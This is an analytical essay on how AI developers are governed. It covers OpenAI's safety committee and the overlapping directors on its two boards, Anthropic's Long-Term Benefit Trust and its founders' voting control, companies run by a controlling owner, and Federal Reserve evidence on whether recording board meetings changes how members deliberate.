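After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and introduced safeguards that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune (2026). The company said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, though it had made them more urgent. In a later essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused work on its most capable models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. It presented these measures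 as the company's own decisions, and the committee may have asked for them or only been told about them.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. The company released Astra within days. The framework, last updated in April 2025, contained no safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that it had classified Astra first and was devising the safeguards as it went.

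Сизов reports that the committee has the final say on releases like this one, so it presumably approved Astra. With no written standard to apply, its members would have had to decide for themselves what was safe enough. The committee's power to go beyond the company's thresholds seems designed for this situation. Members may have used it to demand stronger protections, or accepted what the company proposed. Neither the committee nor OpenAI has published its reasons.

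### Nine directors on both boards

By the autumn of 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

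The agreements had given the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its own board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The California text requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could be read to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, as Christiano was not. Delaware simply required two directors who served only on the Foundation's board, including the committee's chair. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics and published a year after the agreements, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but objects that it was the bare minimum.

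The other two appointments of 2026 increased the overlap between the boards. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident the same day.

The main concern in Not For Private Gain is divided loyalty. The nine owe their duty to the mission as members of the Foundation's board, but as directors of OpenAI Group they must also consider shareholders whenever a decision falls outside safety and security. They are also supposed to oversee OpenAI Group on the Foundation's behalf, which means overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a form of nonprofit control and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders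 such as Microsoft.

The agreements deal with this through annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a director who is confused about which role applies, but it will do little for one who understands both roles and still cares more about the company.

Having some directors sit on both boards does have advantages. A Foundation board of outsiders only would know less about the business and have weaker ties to its staff and partners, and OpenAI's directors had both problems in 2023. Shared directors hear what OpenAI Group's board hears, and employees might accept an unwelcome decision more readily from people they know. Overlap probably makes the Foundation's board somewhat better informed and better able to make its decisions last, but gives it less motive to oppose the company. Since the Foundation's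 special purpose is to stop the company when the company has a financial reason to continue, overlap seems reasonable for a few seats but not for most of the board.

Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six out of ten:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
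- D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer through its Poe service.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez's and Vince's companies are both customers.

The remaining four included Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who is also on the committee.

The agreements require most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, and OpenAI can tell critics that Altman is the only employee on the board. But the directors must also have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, and OpenAI Group's board decides which directors meet that standard. Directors' business ties vary in importance. BNY is a very large bank, and a delayed OpenAI model would hardly affect its results. Sierra's product depends on OpenAI's models, so Taylor has more reason to care when they are released.

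The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI Group. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee towards speed. On a literal reading, the mission-only rule should prevent this, because directors must ignore the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But the money would pay for medical research and other good works, so a director could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity.

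The overlap also affects how hard it would be to dismiss Altman. The July appointments raised the number of non-employee directors on OpenAI Group's board from six to eight, so the two-thirds rule now requires six votes instead of four. But dismissing him through the Foundation has become easier. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could replace the members of OpenAI Group's board who were protecting him. With Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, in favour, four of the eight shared non-employee directors would have to agree, instead of the five needed before Christiano joined. The two nonprofit-only seats therefore carry more influence than two votes out of eleven suggests, provided that both holders are willing to use them and the staff do not revolt in the meantime.

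### A part-time committee

The committee's members are part-time directors who review the work of a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has full-time staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

Taylor gave something like OpenAI's view at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten what the agreements require. That may be too harsh. The question was about research, and safety research needs to happen close to the models, though a committee can review research that it could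 not have done itself.

The committee still needs a way to check that work. Without analysts of its own, it learns about a model from the people who want to release it. Kolter's account shows that members do ask for more data, but they can only ask about risks they have thought of or heard about. They may not have thought of or heard about a test that ran without monitors in May 2026. A few full-time staff with access to internal incident reports could look for problems like this between meetings.

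OpenAI Group must already provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, it is probably not because Altman refused and nobody could overrule him. More likely, the committee has not asked or the Foundation's board has not backed it. To back it, nine of that board's members would have to ask their own company for the resources.

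The agreement on this support is unpublished, and there may be staff whom outsiders don't know about. OpenAI has also begun letting outside groups assess its models from inside the company, which it announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these groups' findings reach the committee directly, they could give it a second source of information.

### Which decisions count as safety and security

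The committee's approval right and the mission-only rule both depend on what "safety and security" covers. Two documents should show this: the nonprofit board's resolution of September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI has published neither, although California was to receive a copy of the contract.

OpenAI surely needs the committee's approval to release a new model. It is much less certain whether the company needed approval to resume testing on July 7 or to sign its contract with the Pentagon in February 2026. Not For Private Gain also calls for the mission to come first in OpenAI's lobbying, where the company may have a commercial interest in weaker rules, but the agreements don't explicitly cover lobbying.

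A narrow reading of "safety and security" would weaken two restraints. If a decision falls outside that category, the committee has no right to approve it, and OpenAI Group's directors go back to weighing shareholders' interests. Executives will normally be the first to decide whether something needs the committee's attention. They have a strong incentive to decide that an awkward case does not, and the committee may never hear of decisions they classify as ordinary business.

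The company's written policies leave a similar gap. The *Preparedness Framework* covers models used internally, while the newer framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with state law mostly covers models released to the public. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that OpenAI will take the older commitments less seriously because breaking them carries no legal penalty. The *Preparedness Framework* also predates the restructuring and does not mention that the committee can halt a release.

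OpenAI has defended its conduct in general terms. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and that its critics' legal arguments failed once the facts were understood. The letter predates the final agreements, so it doesn't resolve questions about what they mean. Publishing the relevant clauses would resolve most of those questions. A company has good reasons to keep the details of its security secret, but a list of the decisions that need a committee's approval would hardly help an attacker.

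### The first mission report

The agreements give the public one regular source of information, a report that OpenAI Group must publish at least once a year to demonstrate its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, which suggests that the first report was due by late October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a report at any time in 2026 would meet the requirement.

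No official account of the committee's first year is therefore available, and the report may not include one when it is published. The report must show progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could meet that requirement by writing about medical research and the number of people who use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain has asked for more, including when and why the committee delayed models, what staff it has, how it learned of safety incidents, and what part it played before the Hugging Face attack.

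The attorneys general can ask such questions in private. OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee. These arrangements evidently did not satisfy Bonta, who sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident in November 2026 and accused them of withholding information. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and pointed to its technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

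## Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. The trust can't halt a model release or dismiss an executive, but the board can do both. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has power over model releases.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and put an early version of the trust into their first investment agreements in 2021. In 2023 the company created Class T shares, which let the trust elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money, until it could elect a majority within four years. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct it before the trust had full power.

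The trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit and public benefit, as its legal form requires. The company expected them to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives have good reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor then gets to market first.

As Anthropic prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026, it kept the trust but arranged for its seven founders to hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported the plan while the company was asking existing shareholders to approve it.

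### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. They consult Anthropic on these choices, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The company can therefore influence who oversees it, though outsiders don't know how much.

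Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees as of October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

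At least nine people have held these five seats in just over three years. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined early in 2026 and had left by October. Trustees who stay for a year or two have little time to learn how the company works. One-year terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop a colleague who causes trouble, although nobody has reported this happening.

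Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four are weakest in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees and the clearest specialist in the subject, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him. The newsletter writer thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees need to know enough to tell whether the directors they choose are asking executives the right questions, even if they couldn't train a model themselves.

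### What the trustees hear, and when

The trust's special share entitles it to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the charter in force before the share offering, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elected, but no power to veto the action.

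Neither example covers an ordinary decision to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it explained that the trustees also advise the board and executives, so they presumably hear about many such decisions informally. The executives then largely decide how much the trustees hear.

A thesythesis.ai post in *The Filing* describes a stronger right, under which the trust can request an external review of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. If that is correct, the trustees can check what executives tell them, but they must first know that something needs checking. OpenAI's staff misread the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and a trustee in a similar situation would have had no reason to request a review of events nobody had mentioned.

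### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. Before the share offering, the common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. Investors elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in October, according to loops.

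Narasimhan's appointment in April had given the trust's directors a majority of four to three, but Kreps's resignation a month later left three on each side. For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so if the directors had split evenly over whether to release a model, Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by electing a fourth director.

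The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust put both of them on the board. Neither has a background in AI research, though Narasimhan comes from an industry in which companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general give its safety committee some protection. No such agreement covers Anthropic's committee, so Anthropic's board could presumably change the committee's powers by an ordinary vote.

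Because a single shareholder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so an executive helps pick candidates for a board that the trust was meant to make independent of executives.

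### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes five classes of shares, only two of which carry a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together worth 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few specified matters | No |
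| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

General votes cover most questions put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

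The seven founders each have one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of them therefore control it, so the two Amodeis need two allies. As founders leave, the majority needed falls to three when five remain and two when three remain. If the Amodeis and one other founder were the last to stay, the brother and sister could control most of the company's general votes by themselves. The share expires once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

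If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, so the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. Such a disagreement among the founders seems unlikely soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a group that has stayed united since it left OpenAI.

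The founders argue that the Class F share protects the company's mission from investors who want quick returns. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, so they have less reason to take risks for profit than a founder who owned most of the company. The Class F share lets them keep control after they give those shares away.

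The pledge reduces this motive without removing it. Each founder holds roughly 1.4% of the company. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected in October, this stake would be worth more than $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% would still have over $4 billion. People who believe their company should lead the field may also take risks for reasons unrelated to money.

Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no general votes. They still have influence, because Anthropic depends on their computers. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to figures quoted by thezvi. If the directors wanted a long pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power it was not using. Microsoft similarly had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat. Its offer of jobs did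 more to reverse Altman's dismissal than a seat would have.

### Dismissing the chief executive

If the trustees come to believe that the chief executive is hiding a serious danger, they can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have to work through the board, where dismissal takes four votes if all seven directors attend.

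If the trust has elected four directors and all four agree, the motion passes four to three. If one of them refuses, the trustees can remove that director, elect someone else and try again. That would take time, and the chief executive would know what was coming.

With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote to dismiss the chief executive is three to three. He may not break a tie in which he has a conflict of interest, but a tied motion fails anyway. The trust's three directors could not hold a valid meeting on their own, because Delaware's default rule requires more than half of the full board to be present. Four directors could, and they could dismiss him whether or not the others came.

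The founders could not stop this by removing the trust's directors, because only the trust can remove them at will. Under Delaware's default rules, other shareholders need cause, such as serious misconduct, to remove a director elected by a separate class. But the founders would keep control of the other three seats, so Amodei could lose his job as chief executive and remain a director. In 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman from both positions at once.

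The trust's directors would also need a successor to Amodei. Many of the obvious internal candidates are founders who help run Anthropic, hold a vote in the Class F share, and have worked with Amodei since they started the company together. Within days of firing Altman, OpenAI's directors learned that their interim chief executive wanted him back. Anthropic's directors could choose an outsider instead, but that person would have to win over about 5,300 employees, many of whom presumably joined because of the founders.

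Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. They also have votes, which may let them help overrule the trust.

### Changing or abolishing the trust

The designers of Anthropic's trust provided several ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic called this last route a failsafe and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust became more powerful.

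The failsafe soon attracted criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to it and to a clause about who can enforce the trust agreement. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead. The company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If the trustees were too timid to restrain the company and its shareholders, those same parties would be the ones entitled to sue them.

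Outsiders have struggled to establish how large a supermajority is needed to override the trust. loops found nothing in the charter letting other shareholders do so, and inferred that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. One reported figure is 85%. But thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

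These two claims can't both be true if the 85% refers to general votes. The founders' special share supplies 50.1 percentage points, and Class A shares supply the other 49.9. Reaching 85% would take another 34.9 points, or about 70% of all Class A votes. The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, a tenth of the whole company. Their fraction of Class A is larger, because the company also has Class N shares, which do not vote. But even if half of the company's shares were Class N, the founders would hold only a fifth of Class A. Employees would have to hold another half of Class A, which seems far more than they are likely to own.

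Class E probably explains the difference. It gives employees votes on a few special matters, and Anthropic might have created it for matters like changing the trust. If Class E votes carry enough weight in that decision, founders and employees could reach 85% with little or no help from the public. Alternatively, the figure may come from the rules for the private company, and Anthropic may have changed the count when it created the new classes. The prospectus is more recent, so thezvi's account is the better guide to who could win such a vote today.

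The exact count affects whether public shareholders have a say, but it matters less for the balance between the trust and the founders. On either reading, the founders can't abolish the trust alone. If their 50.1% counts towards the total, nobody else can reach 85% without them.

Before the offering, critics feared that investors would abolish Anthropic's trust. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement. The founders' voting share makes it much harder for investors to do so, but it also gives a leading role in any such vote to the executives the trust is meant to oversee.

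Employees may therefore decide a serious dispute. They receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so early employees who pledged generously will have the most votes. These employees may care more than most about the company's mission and might support trustees who had evidence of real danger, but they have also worked with the founders the longest. At OpenAI, even the employees who cared about safety had little reason to trust a board that would not explain itself. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they acted on confidential information.

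Class E expires together with Class F. After that, the trust would have the most power in the company, and the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. thezvi expects this to happen long after the most important advances in AI, so the founders will probably still be there for the decisions that matter most.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main visible activity has been appointing directors. It also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. This suggests that the trustees hear about at least some major releases in advance and that executives are willing to discuss them. But it is weak evidence that the trust could stop a release the executives wanted, because they had their own reasons to hold this model back.

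No public clash with management has tested Anthropic's trust. The company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude did not pit the trustees against the executives.

Sceptics think there has been no clash because the trust is weak. Anthropic chose the first trustees and has a say in choosing new ones. The trustees depend on the company for much of their information. They left a board seat empty for months, although filling it would have given their directors a majority. The founders could overrule them with enough employees' support. Trustees who understand all this might avoid any fight they expect to lose, and to outsiders their caution would look like agreement.

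Defenders of the trust can reply that its job is to choose good directors to oversee the company, not to confront the company's leaders itself. Hastings and Narasimhan do not depend on Anthropic for their careers or reputations, and neither the founders nor investors can vote them out at will. An executive who knows this may drop a reckless plan before it reaches the board.

The supermarket chain Market Basket offers some support for this view. The years when the chief executive's sisters were filling board seats would have looked uneventful, but their appointments made it possible to dismiss him in 2025. The comparison is limited because the sisters owned much of the company, and no block of staff votes could take away their right to elect directors.

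The empty seat is the strongest public evidence for the sceptics, though it doesn't prove that the trustees are captured. Kreps probably left because of a conflict of interest, and few people with the right experience have the time and are free of ties to a competitor or customer. But the trust works through appointments, so it has to make them, and trustees who expected a serious disagreement would surely have filled the seat quickly.

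The trust seems likely to help most with moderate disagreements, such as whether to spend another month testing a model. Four directors who owe nothing to the executives can insist on the extra month, and few employees would revolt over it. If the trustees wanted to remove a founder or give up a large part of the business, they would have the authority to begin, but would probably need support from some founders or many employees to succeed. Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down make such a conflict less likely, though they would not settle a dispute over a particular model.

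### Companies with a controlling owner

At some other AI developers, one person or a parent company holds most of the votes, and no separate body elects a majority of the board. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, through shares that carry extra votes. If Meta's board voted to delay a model, Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace the directors and release it anyway. They could dismiss him as chief executive first, but the new directors could rehire him.

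Shareholders have even less power than directors in such a company. Activists tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. The pressure that led to the payment came from outside shareholder votes.

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which went public in 2026 with a share structure that concentrated power in his hands. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, so a safety committee or a group of independent directors at xAI would last only as long as SpaceX's leadership wanted. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of general votes, but there are seven of them, and their votes do not elect the trust's four directors.

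A parent company can refuse to share control, as Google did with DeepMind, the London AI lab it bought in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. They considered forms that nonprofit groups use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. Google planned to have an ethics board, made up mostly of its own senior executives, oversee the lab's work.

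DeepMind's leaders had the motive to limit their owner's control and knew the technology as well as anyone, but they lacked the authority. Google owned the lab and paid for its research, so DeepMind could have independent governance only if Google granted it. The researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but they would have needed another source of money and computing power, and probably another owner.

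Changing who sits on the board can still help in these companies. Independent directors may notice a danger, persuade the controlling owner to take it seriously, or resign publicly if they fail. But the owner can ignore their advice, and can choose directors who won't give it.

A controlling owner can also agree to a binding limit. Zuckerberg could support a charter amendment giving an outside body its own class of shares and the right to elect most of Meta's directors, and he could make the change hard to reverse. Anthropic's founders agreed to something like this when the company was young and its structure easy to change. Zuckerberg and Musk already run very large companies and have little reason to give up control unless a government, or people they can't do without, insist on it.

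## Recording board meetings

Even a controlling owner such as Zuckerberg could agree to record board meetings, because a recording does not take away any of the owner's votes. But executives may explain risks more carefully, and directors may object more readily, if someone can later check what they said.

"Transparency" can mean at least four different measures, depending on who sees the record and when:

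| Measure | Who can see the record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private minutes | Directors, and sometimes shareholders or a court | Shareholders and courts usually see them only after something has gone wrong |
| Recordings that a regulator can inspect | Officials who must keep them confidential | Whenever the officials ask |
| Recordings published after a delay | Everyone | After a fixed period, such as five years |
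| Live broadcast | Everyone | Immediately |

Delaware requires companies to have an officer record what happens at board meetings, but the minutes often list little more than who attended, which subjects came up and what the board decided. Companies that tape a meeting to help write the minutes usually erase the tape afterwards, partly because an opponent could demand it in a lawsuit.

No frontier AI developer appears to publish recordings of its board meetings or let a regulator listen to them, and hardly anyone has proposed that they should. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest detailed proposal, which is that developers keep a written register of important decisions. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would see a summary. For now, outsiders depend on chance disclosures, such as when Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's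 internal records public.

From its founding, OpenAI told the US tax authorities that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and rules on conflicts of interest. After Altman's reinstatement, when outsiders had most reason to use this promise, OpenAI refused to release its current governing documents and conflict rules, and nobody could make it do so. Those documents could have shown how much power the new board had over Altman's outside investments, which had worried some of the old directors.

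### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence about recording comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. Nineteen people take part in its discussions: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Only twelve of them vote at any one time.

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly complete transcript and kept a copy. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.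 Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

This is an unusually good natural experiment because researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what the same people said when they expected publication. The published version of the study, *Transparency & Deliberation* (2018), covers the four years on either side of the change and follows the 19 members who were serving when it happened. It separates the discussion of the economy, which members prepare in advance, from the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chair's proposal. The table shows how the average member's contribution changed.

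| Per member, per meeting | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16% |
| Questions asked | −3% | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

Members made fewer statements and asked fewer questions during the discussion of the economy, but the drops are small enough to be due to chance. In the discussion of policy, they spoke at greater length, cited more figures and asked each other fewer questions, which looks like people reading out prepared remarks.

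Some of this may have other causes. The economy changed over those eight years, and after 1993 the staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

The change affected newcomers in two ways. In discussions of the economy, their use of numbers rose by about 48% of the earlier average, relative to a colleague with twenty more years at the Federal Reserve. They also raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing harder. In discussions of policy, relative to the same colleague, their questions fell by 52% of the earlier average and their statements by 34%. They also kept to a narrower set of topics and used slightly less language associated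 with dissent. Repeating the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990 showed almost none of these differences, so the pattern probably hadn't started before the actual change.

To see which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how often the topics one member raised later came up in other members' remarks. By this measure, newcomers gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

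That is encouraging for a committee that needs good data, but less so for a board that may have to stop its chief executive. A newcomer who brought useful figures and never contradicted Greenspan could score highly on this measure of influence. A director who has excellent figures on a model's dangers but goes along with its release has not restrained the chief executive.

### Fewer objections

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied disagreement directly, using records of the positions members voiced at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. These positions differ from the formal votes because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. After 1993, members voiced less dissent from the chair's proposals. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports the same reluctance to dissent over interest rates and over what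 the committee should signal about future policy.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, count dissents in 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it. Voiced dissents fell from 48 to 27, and dissenting votes from 35 to 13. Voiced dissents fell more steeply among the governors, from 17 to 5, than among the regional presidents, from 31 to 22.

Swank and colleagues doubt that members simply had less to disagree about in the later period, because the committee changed interest rates ten times then and only five times in the earlier one, and some of the increases were unpopular with the Clinton administration. A change in the members themselves is harder to rule out, since new governors joined during these years. Lacker (2024), writing about more recent years, treats a scarcity of dissenting votes as a sign that the committee's views had become less diverse, but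 a count of dissents can't distinguish members who agree from members who are keeping quiet.

Fewer objections may not mean worse decisions, either. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 and also found that disagreement fell on average, more among governors than among presidents. They then estimated how often members recommended the right policy, using a model of how members respond to information, their own leanings and the wish for a good reputation.

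By this estimate, publication made members' recommendations more accurate overall, mainly because members who habitually favoured high or low rates suppressed that bias to look competent and impartial. Publication helped in recessions but did some harm in booms. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that each meeting had a right answer which some experts could see. Still, this finding is the best reason to think that records could help an AI company, because directors with money or friendships at stake might also suppress their bias and vote more impartially.

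How publishing the records of board meetings affects directors would depend on whom they want to impress. A Federal Reserve governor serves a fourteen-year term and usually cares what economists think. A director of an AI company may care most about investors and other chief executives, who might admire a bold release. Publication could then add pressure on that director to approve one.

### Seeing the decision before the result

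*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) explains why watching an expert more closely can backfire. Knowing how the expert's actions turned out always helps the employer, but knowing the actions themselves can do harm, because the expert may ignore useful evidence and do whatever people expect a capable expert to do.

Suppose, for example, that one in five proposed model releases is dangerous. Half of all directors always judge the danger correctly, the other half are right only 70% of the time, and directors don't know which kind they are. If a director sees signs of danger, there is a 59% chance that the danger is real, which is surely enough reason to speak up.

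But only weak judges raise false alarms, so an outsider who sees just the objection will lower the estimated chance that this director is an excellent judge from 50% to 34%. If the director approves the release, the estimate rises from 50% to 56%. A director who cares enough about reputation will therefore approve it.

The incentive reverses if the outsider also learns whether the model was dangerous. An objection then leaves the director's expected reputation at 34%, and silence leaves it at 24%, because an excellent judge would never have missed a real danger. (Both calculations assume that outsiders expect directors to speak honestly.)

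*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* identifies two harms from this conformity. The expert is more likely to make the wrong decision, and the employer finds it harder to tell good experts from bad ones because they all behave alike. Whether these harms arise depends on the kind of information the expert has.

Directors of an AI company seem quite exposed to the pressure to look confident on the record. Central bankers learn within a year or two roughly what their interest rates did, but if an AI company's board cancels a release, nobody may ever find out whether the model was dangerous, so the director who objected gets no credit. A reckless release, meanwhile, will often turn out fine. This is a reason to publish results before debates. Records of incidents, failed tests and warnings that proved correct would let outsiders judge directors by more than how confident they seemed.

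### Minutes in court

Private minutes can already cost a company money, because Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. A shareholder used this right before suing over Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Early in a case, Delaware judges may infer that a discussion missing from the records never took place, so the lack of food safety discussions in Blue Bell's minutes became the main evidence.

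The shareholders who sued Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes obtained more than 44,000 documents. The board papers showed that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that the company had no system for passing employees' safety complaints to the board. A judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and Boeing settled soon afterwards. The directors' insurers paid, so the case threatened the directors personally less than the size of the settlement suggests.

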